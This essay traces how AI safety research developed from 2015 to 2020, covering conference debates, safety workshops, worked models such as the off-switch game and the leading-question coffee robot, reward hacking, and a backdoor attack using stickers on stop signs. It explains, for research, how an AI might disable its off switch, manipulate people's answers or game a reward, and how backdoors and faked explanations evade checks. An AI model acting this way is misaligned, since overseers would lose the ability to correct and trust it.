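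The answer is only partly convincing. When a program fits a line to data by ordinary least squares, one wildly wrong point can pull the line towards it. A robust loss function limits the pull of any single point. But it still relies on most of the data being right, and it can't add something people care about that the designers left out.

### Can anyone forecast human-level AI?

The second panel discussed whether researchers would succeed in building human-level AI, and if so when and how. Much of the discussion was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle a wide variety of problems, as people do, rather than one narrow task.

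Ng was already known for comparing this worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Bostrom, had quoted the line less than three weeks earlier without naming Ng. In Montreal Ng referred instead to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system to the Sun, but accounts differ on the comparison. Krakovna reports that Ng compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation there. Hyland, who was taking notes, reports that Ng compared *working on* AGI to working on colonising Alpha Centauri, and forming a committee about evil robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. If Hyland is right, Ng thought it was too early even to try to build AGI.

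Ng's main argument was that predictions about anything more than five years away are useless, because even superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, can't predict that far ahead. Shanahan, who chaired the panel, pointed out that if nobody knows anything about the world beyond five years, nobody can rule out AGI in twenty.

Shanahan's reply is a good one, and Ng hadn't kept to the five-year rule anyway. Shakirov (2016), in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence*, quotes Ng as saying that AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which is a forecast, though a hedged one. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, was more consistent and refused to predict anything more than five years ahead. Legg had published a forecast for AGI that gave 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. Shakirov thought there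 was a reasonably high chance of human-level AI within five to ten years.

Estimates that range from five years to thousands support Ng's view that experts can't forecast this. But they are a reason to be uncertain, and Ng treated them as a reason to expect a long wait. Progress since 2015 has also made hundreds of years look like a bad guess.

Still, Shanahan's reply shows only that AGI in twenty years is possible. Deciding how much safety research to do also requires some idea of how likely it is, and whether research done now would be useful when it arrives. The comparison with Mars is stronger here than the forecasting argument, because a Mars colony would fill up slowly, so the settlers would have plenty of warning and know much more about the problem than anyone does today. If AGI comes with as much warning, most safety research can wait.

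Several panellists expected AGI to come gradually. Hyland recorded the remark that it "will not be an event", because researchers would add one capability after another and the resulting systems would have different strengths and weaknesses from people. LeCun compared the work ahead to crossing mountains in fog, with some peaks in view and an unknown number behind them. He and Ng thought research might stall for years, as it had before. Someone suggested that people might eventually see the moment when computers could read general text as the turning point.

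Gradual progress can still be fast, though, and Legg wanted to have some answers before anyone needed them. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, gave a reason for safety research that didn't depend on AGI. He had written in *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon* (2015) that hype about AI was far ahead of reality, and that a program that learns to spot a cat after seeing 10 million video frames is a long way from understanding what a cat is. But he told the symposium that people needed to prepare for "better AI" as well as for AGI, since systems already had problems with security and risk.

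### Would machines have drives?

LeCun also argued that intelligent machines, whenever they arrived, would lack the drives "that make humans do bad things to each other". He saw no reason to build in curiosity or an instinct for self-preservation. Human intelligence is the only example people have, he said, so they imagine that intelligent machines would resemble them. People also think of their own minds as general, but LeCun said that evolution shaped human minds for survival and that they are bad at many things, including adding numbers.

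Bostrom could have agreed with much of this, since *Superintelligence* also warns against assuming that an AI would want what people want. He and the machine learning researchers differed over whether an AI would try to preserve itself only if engineers built that in. Stuart Russell had argued that engineers wouldn't need to. Taylor and colleagues (2016) quote his claim that a capable system will want to keep existing and to acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". Soares and colleagues' paper on corrigibility had given the same reason for an AI to resist shutdown, which doesn't depend on the AI fearing death.

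This seems to answer LeCun's argument. LeCun was probably right that machines wouldn't inherit spite or jealousy, which account for a good deal of the harm people do. But his argument from drives doesn't cover a machine that gets in people's way because they are an obstacle to its task. Russell's claim is also limited to systems that can plan ahead and understand that someone might switch them off, and a 2015 image classifier could do neither.

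### Bostrom and Liang

Bostrom spoke for twenty minutes after dinner. The programme from Osborne and colleagues lists him only in the evening sessions, so the remarks Conn reports must come from this talk or the panel that followed. Bostrom thought the steam engine was the wrong comparison for thinking machines and the rise of the human species a better one. He also thought a superintelligent AI would be the last invention people ever had to make.

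Bostrom was optimistic about unemployment, saying that aristocrats, children and retired people had always lived without jobs and had found ways to enjoy themselves. These groups all have other means of support, so the comparison only helps if displaced workers have an income too. Participants discussed a basic income but worried that being out of work would still harm people psychologically.

In a TED talk the same year, Bostrom explained why he expected less warning than the others did. In the excerpt that CSER published, he says that most people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He thought this picture was wrong for AI. On a scale that starts with very simple minds, the two would be close together, and a machine that had taken decades to reach the village idiot's level might soon pass Einstein's.

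That is hard to reconcile with Conn's report that all the panellists expected AI to improve incrementally. Bostrom might have accepted that the early steps would be small, but in *Superintelligence* he takes seriously the possibility that the last ones would be very quick. Conn probably overstated how much the panellists agreed.

The field had mostly not accepted these views when Bostrom spoke. The New Yorker reported that many prominent researchers found them implausible or thought they distracted from more immediate problems, partly because AI could "barely guide robots to open doors". At a crowded NIPS workshop that week, the roboticist Sergey Levine began with videos of robots falling over while trying to open doors in a competition the previous summer. He then showed newer robots opening a door and screwing on a bottle cap. Krakovna came away with a sense of how fast the field was moving.

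Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, spoke next, on "the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI". A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. It is easy to write one for a program that sorts a list, but nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, so engineers train a system on examples instead. FLI was funding Liang's work on this problem. In *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, Kumar (2016) reports Liang's view that safe AI should rest on realistic, testable assumptions, whereas existing methods mostly just fit the outputs in the training data.

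In slides from a later talk, Liang (2017) described one possible way to improve the specification, which is to require the system to either give the correct answer or say "don't know". Liang and Fereshte Khani had worked out a way to do this for a program that translates questions into a formal language. They assumed that some mapping from words to symbols makes no errors. The program considers every mapping that fits the training data and answers only if they all give the same result.

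For example, suppose that "how" and "many" always appear together in the training questions, and that together they produce one symbol, meaning "count". If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two words' contributions, the data show only that

$$m_1 + m_2 = 1$$

A new question that contains both words gets one "count" symbol under every possible mapping, so the program can answer it. With "many" alone, the result depends on $m_2$, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the program outputs "don't know".

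Liang's program picks two mappings at random and answers if they agree, because checking every mapping would take too long. This works because if the mappings disagree at all, two random ones will almost certainly disagree. In the example, the program would miss the disagreement only if it picked the same value of $m_2$ twice. Liang and Khani tried the method on a standard set of questions about US geography, such as the population of Texas, with 800 for training and 280 for testing.

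The guarantee depends on the assumption that some mapping makes no errors. If every mapping is wrong about a question, they can all agree on the same wrong answer. That is much more likely with messy data such as street scenes than with questions about Texas. Liang also proposed that a system estimate its own error rate on new examples without being given the right answers.

### Which research to start with

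The last panel, whose eight members included Bostrom, Liang, Legg, LeCun and Ng, discussed what research was worth starting if human-level AI would eventually succeed. Legg thought AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized". He thought the media tended to suggest, wrongly, that the risks were imminent, but that the research problems were hard and deserved more thought and money.

Legg proposed four topics. The first was goal-system stability, which means making sure that a system keeps its intended goals as it learns and changes. The second was interruptibility, or being able to stop a system safely, and the third was containment, or running it where it can't affect the outside world. The fourth was to formalise thought experiments, such as those in *Superintelligence*, as mathematical research problems. The book had come out seventeen months earlier.

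In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making at least a million paperclips. It makes them and counts them, but it can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it keeps using resources to make sure. Lawrence objected that an intelligent system would instead hold back when it was uncertain.

Suppose the AI scores 1 if the million paperclips exist and 0 if they don't, and it thinks there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that it has miscounted. If more work would lower this to $\varepsilon'$, the AI's expected score rises by $\varepsilon - \varepsilon'$. That is always more than zero, so Bostrom is right about this AI. Now let the work also cost $c$ points. The AI carries on only if

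$$\varepsilon - \varepsilon' > c$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, even a tiny penalty will stop the AI, so Lawrence is right about this objective. He and Bostrom were assuming different objectives. The formal version also shows that a designer would have to penalize the AI for everything it might use up.

Work of this kind was already under way. That month, a newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's website announced that the AAAI ethics workshop in Phoenix had accepted a MIRI paper, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The paper gave a mathematical model of the claim that agents with very different goals would all try to acquire resources. Russell's answer to LeCun was similar.

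The participants also disagreed about interpretability. According to Krakovna, LeCun thought its main benefit was to make systems more robust. He thought better transfer learning (applying what a system learned on one task to another) would also make them more robust, without making them less effective. Liang said researchers also had to explain to the rest of the world what their systems were doing. LeCun replied that even decision trees, which people usually consider transparent, can be hard to follow. Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft Research said nobody could settle the question without a clearer definition of interpretability.

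A talk the next day gave some support to Liang's side. Hyland heard Rich Caruana describe a model that predicted how patients with pneumonia would fare. The model consisted of readable rules, so people could see it had learned that asthma improves a patient's chances. It probably learned this because asthma patients got to hospital sooner and doctors watched them more closely. The pattern in the data was real, so accuracy on similar data would not have exposed the problem. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed care might have sent asthma patients home.

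Conn was struck by how much the participants agreed. Nearly everyone who spoke was worried about jobs, and Conn wrote that they disagreed more about when to start work on AI safety than about whether to do it. Conn's best evidence was Ng, who was "actually glad" that other people were studying the ethics of AI but didn't want to do it personally. Krakovna went further and wrote that Ng endorsed long-term safety research. This isn't confirmed by Hyland's notes, which record only that Ng didn't mind other people working on AGI, and Ng's own words in Conn's account are about ethics. It is safer to say that Ng had no objection to safety research than that Ng had come to support it.

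## How did safety become a technical subject at ICML and NIPS in 2016 and 2017?

Safety became a technical subject at ICML and NIPS when some machine learning researchers began to describe it as a set of faults they could study in existing systems. In Montreal, Shane Legg had wanted to turn thought experiments about superintelligence into mathematical problems. The workshops of the next two years mostly started with practical problems instead, such as a self-driving car that encounters something new. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) made the case for this approach. Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford co-wrote the paper and helped to organise all four workshops.

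### How the calls for papers changed

In April 2016 Steinhardt invited papers for the first *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* workshop, held at ICML. The organisers asked how anyone could be confident that a system that had worked well in the past would keep working when its inputs were new or someone was trying to fool it. Their examples were autonomous driving and automated surgical assistants. They chose three themes: robustness (coping with unfamiliar or hostile inputs), adaptation (coping with a changed environment), and monitoring (enabling people to tell whether a system was still working and step in if it wasn't).

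Two of the six organisers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, worked at MIRI, but the group mentioned neither superintelligence nor alignment. They came closest when they said they wanted AI to be "robust and beneficial in the long run" and asked how an agent should act when uncertain about its own loss function.

The call for the NIPS workshop, which Steinhardt sent out in September, had two more themes. One was awareness, a system's ability to recognise when its predictions are no longer reliable. The other was value learning, which covered how a system could learn what people want when that is too complicated to write down, and how to make sure the system reflected its users' values. The description in the conference programme, NIPS (2016), omits value learning and lists only the other four themes.

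The same thing happened the next year. The *Final call for Papers for ICML 2017 Workshop on Reliable Machine Learning* (2017) explicitly mentioned value alignment and reward hacking, and also asked for work on how human weaknesses affect a system's guarantees. The description in ICML's *Workshop Program* (2017) went back to robustness, awareness and adaptation, with a sentence about human factors. Researchers who read the calls on mailing lists therefore learned more about the organisers' interest in human values than people who picked a workshop from the programme. The organisers may have planned this, or may just have wanted a shorter description.

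Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made value alignment the subject of *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, a workshop at NIPS in December 2017. They listed three challenges: reliability, including robustness to adversarial data and distributional shift; learning complicated rewards from people; and coping with people and machines that make mistakes or don't have all the facts. Earlier calls had covered much of this but put reliability first, whereas these organisers presented it as something that alignment requires.

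### Five problems with a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in June 2016, the month of the first workshop. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended harmful behaviour by machine learning systems.

Amodei and colleagues wrote that public discussion of accidents had mostly concerned extreme cases, such as a superintelligent agent with the wrong objective. They thought researchers could make progress without discussing these cases, and that doing so could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They didn't dismiss the long-term concern, and expected the problems they described to matter more as AI became more capable. They gave three reasons to start now: reinforcement learning was showing more promise, agents and environments were becoming more complex,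 and more systems were acting without a person checking each decision.

Their running example was an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Closest workshop theme |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster | Value learning |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess | Reward hacking, in the 2017 call |
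| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it can't ask the owner about every object | Monitoring and value learning |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Adaptation, loosely |
| Distributional shift | Clean a factory floor the way it learned to clean an office | Robustness, awareness and adaptation |

Distributional shift is one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016), but it takes up most of the first workshop's call for papers. All the workshop organisers asked about adversaries, while Amodei and colleagues left security to other researchers.

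The largest gap in the April 2016 themes concerns the first two problems, which both come from giving the system the wrong objective. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that such an objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". With the wrong objective, even a perfectly robust robot would knock over the vase. The themes therefore left out most of the problem that had worried Bostrom and MIRI, although monitoring might help someone notice the damage.

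The vase also shows why these problems were suitable for machine learning researchers. A designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but can't list everything else in the office that the robot might break. The obvious general fix is to penalise all change, by measuring the distance $d(s_t, s_0)$ between the room now and the room at the start. A robot with this penalty would also try to stop other people from changing anything. It would be better to compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing:

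$$\text{penalty} = d(s_t,\; s_t^{\text{nothing}})$$

Doing nothing can be harmful, though. A robot that suddenly goes limp while carrying a heavy box will drop it. The penalty also depends on how the designer measures distance. A room with a spinning fan could count as never changing or as constantly changing.

Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot for having the power to cause damage, even if it never used that power. One existing measure, empowerment, is the amount of information that an agent's possible actions can carry about the future. But being able to press a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot either presses it or doesn't. And if somebody writes down everything the robot does, its empowerment is as high as it can be, even if its actions have no other effect. None of these ideas was ready to use, but researchers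 could test them in a small simulation and publish the results.

### Steering the answer and forgetting the crash

At NIPS in Barcelona in December 2016, most of the talks were about making existing systems work. Mykel Kochenderfer spoke about testing a new system for preventing aircraft collisions, and D. Sculley presented a checklist for scoring machine learning products. Yishay Mansour treated prediction as a game against an adversary who can corrupt the inputs in a limited number of ways, and described efficient, near-optimal strategies. Octavian Suciu's *Summoning Demons*, whose title echoes Elon Musk's warning about "summoning the demon", was about software bugs that an attacker could exploit. Only Anca Dragan's *Learning Reliable Objectives* had a title about what a system should aim for.

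Three other papers at the workshop were closer to MIRI's concerns. Krakovna included them in a list of work relevant to long-term safety.

Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied an agent that is still learning its reward function while it tries to maximise it. Armstrong had already warned in Austin that such an agent may want to influence what it learns. To see why, imagine a robot that gets 10 points for bringing coffee to someone who wants coffee. It gets 6 for bringing tea to someone who wants tea, because tea takes longer, and nothing for the wrong drink. Half the people in the office want each. If the robot asks a neutral question and gets honest answers, it expects

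$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 6 = 8$$

The robot could instead ask, "Coffee, as usual?" Suppose that all the coffee drinkers say yes, and so do 80% of the tea drinkers, out of politeness. The robot then hears "coffee" 90% of the time. If its designers have defined its reward by whatever the person says, the leading question is worth

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 6 = 9.6$$

so the robot asks the leading question and gives many tea drinkers coffee.

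Armstrong and Leike discussed ways to reduce this incentive. In the example, one way is to have the robot treat the answer as evidence of a preference the person already had. The robot then knows that it gets nothing for giving coffee to a polite tea drinker. The leading question is worth only $0.5 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 6 = 5.6$, so the robot asks the neutral one. But this works only if the preference already existed and the robot knows that its question distorts the answer. A robot that could turn tea drinkers into coffee drinkers would regain the incentive.

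Zachary Lipton and colleagues dealt with a more immediate problem, which is that a learning system can forget dangers it has learned to avoid. They called this a "Sisyphean curse". A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates how much reward each action will bring. It learns from a store of its recent experiences, so as it improves, it has fewer accidents to learn from. If the store holds the last million steps, a beginner driver that crashes once every thousand steps has about a thousand crashes in its store, but a skilled one that crashes once every ten million steps usually has none. Without those examples, the network gradually forgets to avoid crashes and eventually has another.

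Their remedy, intrinsic fear, is a second model that estimates how likely a situation is to lead to catastrophe within a certain number of steps. This estimate lowers the value the agent gives the situation, even after the crashes have dropped out of its recent experience. The agent still needs some catastrophes to learn from, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. A paper by Matteo Turchetta, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause in that year's main programme addressed the other half of the problem, how to explore without ever entering a situation that can't be undone.

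### The off-switch game

Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell presented a poster called *Should Robots Have Off Switches?* It was about a model that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell had described in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Those four presented the model at the AAAI ethics workshop two months after the poster.

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action but isn't sure how much the human would like it. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the off switch. It can switch itself off. Or it can tell the human its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

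Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that being off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, it expects

$$0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$$

If the robot waits, a human who never makes mistakes will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so its expected payoff is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$. Waiting is worth 4 points more than acting immediately because the human prevents a loss of 10 in 40% of cases. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone, even though it gets no reward for obedience.

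Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer at a rate $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

This is more than 2 when $e$ is below 0.4. If the human is wrong more often than that, the robot does better by ignoring the switch.

The 0.4 is also the probability that the action is bad, which is no coincidence. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability $p$, then acting is worth $20p - 10$ and waiting is worth $10p - 10e$. So for any $p$ above one half, waiting is better when

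$$e < 1 - p$$

The robot defers only to people who are wrong less often than it expects to be. This rule is sensible if the robot judges its own reliability correctly, but it gives little protection if the robot doesn't. A robot that is 99% sure will override anyone with an error rate above 1%, even if its confidence is mistaken. Soares and colleagues had made the same objection to relying on uncertainty.

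If the stakes are higher and the bad outcome is worth −100, acting at once is worth −34, so the robot would do better to switch itself off. Waiting is worth $6 - 46e$, which is positive only if the human errs less than about 13% of the time. If the human errs more often, the robot switches itself off and gets nothing done.

A fixed error rate isn't very realistic, because people make fewer mistakes when a lot depends on the answer. The original paper used a normal distribution for the robot's beliefs and a soft-max model for human mistakes, in which mistakes become rarer as the difference between the options grows. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticised both assumptions as typically unrealistic. It worked out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human mistakes, and proved that this choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable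 Off-Switch Game* (2024) later extended the model.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell looked at what can go wrong if designers reward a robot for complying. If the designers in the example add 3 points for waiting, the robot waits until $e$ reaches 0.7. When the human's choices are no better than a coin toss, waiting is worth 1 point to the human and acting is worth 2, so the bonus makes the human worse off. Similarly, a driverless car should probably not stop on a motorway because a toddler has pressed the button. But a designer who can't be sure that the robot's beliefs are right might accept this loss in return for a robot that stops when someone tells it to.

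### Can a learned objective withstand an optimiser?

A year later, at *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* in Long Beach, Ian Goodfellow argued that an objective learned from people might fail as soon as an agent started to maximise it. Goodfellow's 2014 work had shown how to produce adversarial examples with little computation. Goodfellow had also spoken about them in Barcelona, but the new talk was about what they meant for alignment. The main claim of *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI* (Goodfellow, 2017) is that guaranteeing safety through alignment probably requires solving the problem of adversarial examples first.

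Goodfellow saw alignment as already an old subject, because an image classifier is a model of how people prefer to label pictures. If a program alters a picture to maximise the classifier's score for "airplane", the result can look nothing like an airplane to a person. An agent that maximises a learned reward does the same thing to its reward model, even when nobody is attacking the system. As with the trading plan in Taylor's example, a few random tests would probably miss one bad plan that scores far too high by mistake, but an agent that searches for the highest score will pick it.

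Goodfellow suggested that choosing from things people have liked before might be easier than looking for the best. Taylor's quantilizers had used a similar idea. Even choosing this way was hard for the models of 2017. One program trained to generate pictures of cats put floating symbols next to them, as though the symbols were part of the animal.

Goodfellow also criticised methods that rely on an agent knowing when it is unsure, citing work by Hadfield-Menell and others. Models are often more confident about adversarial examples than about ordinary inputs they get right. In the off-switch game, this means $p$ is close to 1 when the robot is wrong, so it won't wait for the human. This is the strongest argument for keeping alignment and robustness together, because a solution to one fails without the other.

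Goodfellow offered only partial defences. One was thermometer encoding, which replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of on/off values, so that very small changes usually have no effect. Another was ensemble adversarial training, in which a model learns to resist examples made to fool other models as well as those made to fool it. Goodfellow called the remaining work "a long road ahead", and suggested that for alignment, researchers should study the inputs a reward-maximiser would seek out, rather than small changes to pixels.

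Goodfellow wasn't sure that alignment was the right goal either. He noted that people manage to live together even though their values differ and some have bad ones. He thought it might be easier to make machines cautious about large or irreversible effects. On robustness, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) later reviewed popular approaches to alignment that use one model to help align another. It concluded that all of them carried at least some risk that the main system would exploit the helper model.

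Leike's talk came last, before a general discussion of open problems. NIPS listed it only by its title, *Learning Reward Functions* (Leike, 2017), but Leike had just worked on a method for doing this. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A model learns to give each clip a score $r$ that predicts these choices:

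$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If they choose B more often than the predicted 27%, training moves the scores closer together. The agent then uses the scores as its reward. With feedback on about 0.1% of their interactions, agents learned to play Atari games and to walk in simulation without access to the real reward function. The people comparing the clips did not have to be experts.

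Goodfellow mentioned that an agent had learned to do a backflip from such feedback, and asked whether the method also made the agent robust. The method doesn't remove the problem, because the agent still maximises a learned model. The next year, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) made reward models the centre of a larger research plan. David Krueger had co-organised the workshop.

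In *Predicting Slow Judgment*, Owain Evans of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed that an agent take the action a person would rate highest after, say, five days of thought and research. People approve of some things at first glance that they would reject after thinking about them. Nobody can give that much time to every action, so the agent has to predict the slow judgment from many quick ones. An agent trained only on quick judgments might do well at first, but Evans expected its goals to diverge from what people would want on reflection.

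Evans and colleagues at Ought, a research organisation, built two sets of 500 questions to test this. One set contained estimation problems, such as whether the driving distance from London to Amsterdam is under 371 miles. The other contained politicians' statements that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had judged. Participants gave a probability after a few seconds and could revise it three times, each time with longer to think. For the political statements, they could also search the web.

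| | Guessing by base rate | Quickest judgments | Slowest judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation | 51% correct | 59% | 79% |
| Political statements | 52% correct | 56% | 65% |

Quick judgments were therefore informative, though less so than slower ones. When Evans kept the total cost of human work fixed, models predicted better from a mixture of quick and slower judgments than from mostly quick ones.

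However, people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy. On the political statements, their squared error, which weights confident mistakes heavily, tended to rise as they spent longer. Someone who is always certain can have a higher error than someone who always answers 50%. If the certain person is right 65% of the time, their average squared error is 0.35, compared with 0.25 for the other. Nine minutes with a search engine is much less than five days of thought, but the result gives reason to doubt that a slower judgment is always a better target. These questions also had factual answers, while Evans was ultimately interested in judgments that depend on what people value. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes the project as a simplified test for alignment, and says that a trustworthy system should recognise an unfamiliar situation and act cautiously, for example by asking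 a person. This was the topic called "awareness" in the *Reliable Machine Learning* calls for papers.

### Did "reliability" widen the audience or dilute the subject?

The organisers never explained why they chose to talk about reliability. They had other terms available, since in the year of the first workshop Taylor and Critch also co-wrote *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) with Yudkowsky and others, which is openly about systems that become "increasingly intelligent and autonomous". *Concrete Problems*, which Steinhardt co-wrote, suggests one reason. It argued that talk of superintelligence made discussions less precise.

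The wording probably brought in more people. In the NIPS call, Steinhardt said the organisers wanted to bring together researchers in security, causal inference and human-robot interaction, and the Barcelona programme had speakers from several such fields. Fewer of them would probably have come to a workshop on superintelligence. CSER, one of the sponsors, said the workshop had "encouraged leading AI researchers to publish on AI safety".

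CSER described all 29 papers there as work on AI safety. That is a generous use of the term, and it gives the worry about dilution some basis. The contributed talks included one on a debugging tool and another on forecasters who misreport their beliefs for their own benefit. Both subjects are useful, but a researcher could work on either for a whole career without asking whether a capable system has the right goal. Krakovna was pleased to see so much safety work at NIPS in 2016 but wanted more variety, since most of the papers relevant to long-term safety were about inverse reinforcement learning.

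Still, alignment doesn't seem to have been neglected. The organisers kept asking for work on human values in their calls, and Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and David Duvenaud, who had organised the Barcelona workshop together, all helped organise *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* a year later. Some speakers also returned, including Anqi Liu, who spoke about distributional shift at both workshops. Filling a day with alignment would have been harder if the reliability workshops had drawn people away from it. Goodfellow's talk in Long Beach is the best evidence that the wider approach was useful, because it used research on image classifiers to find a weakness in plans for much more capable systems.

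By then some of this work had also reached the main programme of NIPS. In *NIPS 2017 Notes*, David Abel (2017) recorded a reinforcement learning session that included a paper on safe interruptibility, which Hadrien Hendrikx also spoke about at the workshop. The same session included *Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell and others, in which an agent treats the reward function it is given as evidence of what its designer wanted. Abel, who had presented work in Phoenix on ethical decisions, put that paper on a reading list, but on the Saturday of *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* he went to a workshop on hierarchical reinforcement learning.

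## What kinds of safety workshop ran from 2018 to 2020?

Most safety workshops in these years either combined AI with safety engineering or stayed within machine learning. Safety engineers assess whether an aircraft, a car or a medical device is safe enough to use. SafeAI at AAAI and AISafety at IJCAI brought them together with AI researchers. The workshops at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR were mainly about models that fail on unfamiliar inputs. Both kinds of workshop included papers on value alignment. NIPS had hosted a workshop mainly about alignment, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, in 2017, but there is no sign that ICML or NeurIPS hosted one from 2018 to 2020.

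In 2018, ICML and IJCAI both met in Stockholm and, as IJCAI announced, shared one workshop programme with a conference on multi-agent systems. The programme included a workshop on deep learning for safety-critical engineering, according to ICML's *DISE1*. That December, NeurIPS held a workshop called *Security in Machine Learning*.

### Why machine learning troubles safety engineers

SafeAI first met in Honolulu in January 2019, and its organisers told authors that safety "should not be an option, but a design principle". The organisers of AISafety, which met in Macao that August, wrote that the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering were inadequate for systems that learn.

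A train, for example, must not move while its doors are open. An engineer can point to the few lines of code that enforce this rule and test them. An image classifier has no such lines, and its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training.

Self-driving cars have this problem, and both workshops held a session on them in 2019. In Honolulu, Philip Koopman and Frank Fratrik asked how many operational design domains, objects and events a car has to handle. An operational design domain is the set of conditions a car is meant to drive in, such as dry motorways by day. Ten kinds of weather, 20 kinds of road, 50 kinds of object and 30 things an object might do would make 300,000 combinations, far too many to test one by one on a road. Saasha Nair and colleagues presented networks that monitor a car by predicting crashes. For the Macao workshop, dblp lists a paper on "natural perturbations",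 changes to an image that can fool a network even though no attacker made them.

Participants at SafeAI's second meeting, in New York in February 2020, voted on the best paper, and SafeAI gave the award to two papers about uncertainty. One used measures chosen for safety to compare methods for estimating a neural network's uncertainty. The other applied uncertainty in a car's perception to a set of rules for safe driving.

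### Assurance cases

The New York workshop also had a session on assurance cases. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It breaks one broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to test.

Imagine a robot cart that carries medicines around a hospital. The broad claim is that it won't injure anyone in the corridors. Its makers might support this as follows:

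| Smaller claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The camera detects anyone within three metres | No misses in 3,000 test encounters |
| After detecting someone, the cart stops within one metre | Braking tests with a full load on a wet floor |
| If the camera fails, the cart stops | Engineers disconnect the camera during test runs |

Setting the argument out like this makes it easier to challenge. If the 3,000 encounters were independent, the makers can be 95% confident that the camera misses fewer than about one person in 1,000. But a cart that passes 500 people a day could still miss someone every two days, so it needs a second safeguard, such as a bumper that stops it on contact. And if nobody in the tests was lying on the floor, the 3,000 encounters don't show whether the camera would detect a patient who has fallen. This is another example of distributional shift, and an assurance case at least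 gives a reviewer an obvious place to ask about it.

Picardi, Paterson and Hawkins (2020) offered reusable templates for assurance arguments in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. They noted that some machine learning components reportedly outperform people, but a lack of assurance restricts their use where safety is at stake. In the same session, Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Colin Smith discussed how a learned component can contribute to a hazard.

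Two other papers that day suggest that some evidence is easy to fake. Engineers often use separate tools to explain a finished model's answers. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to hide a model's biases from such tools, and Botty Dimanov and colleagues trained models in a way that hid their unfairness from several of them. A company could therefore produce reassuring explanations of a biased model to get its assurance case passed, so a reviewer should probably give little weight to explanations from a supplier's own tools.

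### A sticker on a stop sign

According to CSER, a team from IBM Research won the best paper award in Honolulu for a way to detect tampering that ordinary tests miss. In the winning paper, *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) considered an attacker who can slip examples into a network's training data but can't interfere with the training itself.

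Suppose the network reads street signs. The attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a small sticker on them to the training data and labels them as speed limits. The network learns to read ordinary stop signs correctly, but to read any stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the network still passes its tests because the test pictures have no stickers. An attacker using an adversarial example has to tailor it to a particular image or model, but this attacker can put the same sticker on any stop sign.

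Chen and colleagues reasoned that the network gives a real speed limit and a stickered stop sign the same label for different reasons. The difference should be visible in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. Run all the training examples through it and record the activations in the last layer before the answer.
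3. For each label, compress the activations to about ten numbers per example and sort the examples into two clusters.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

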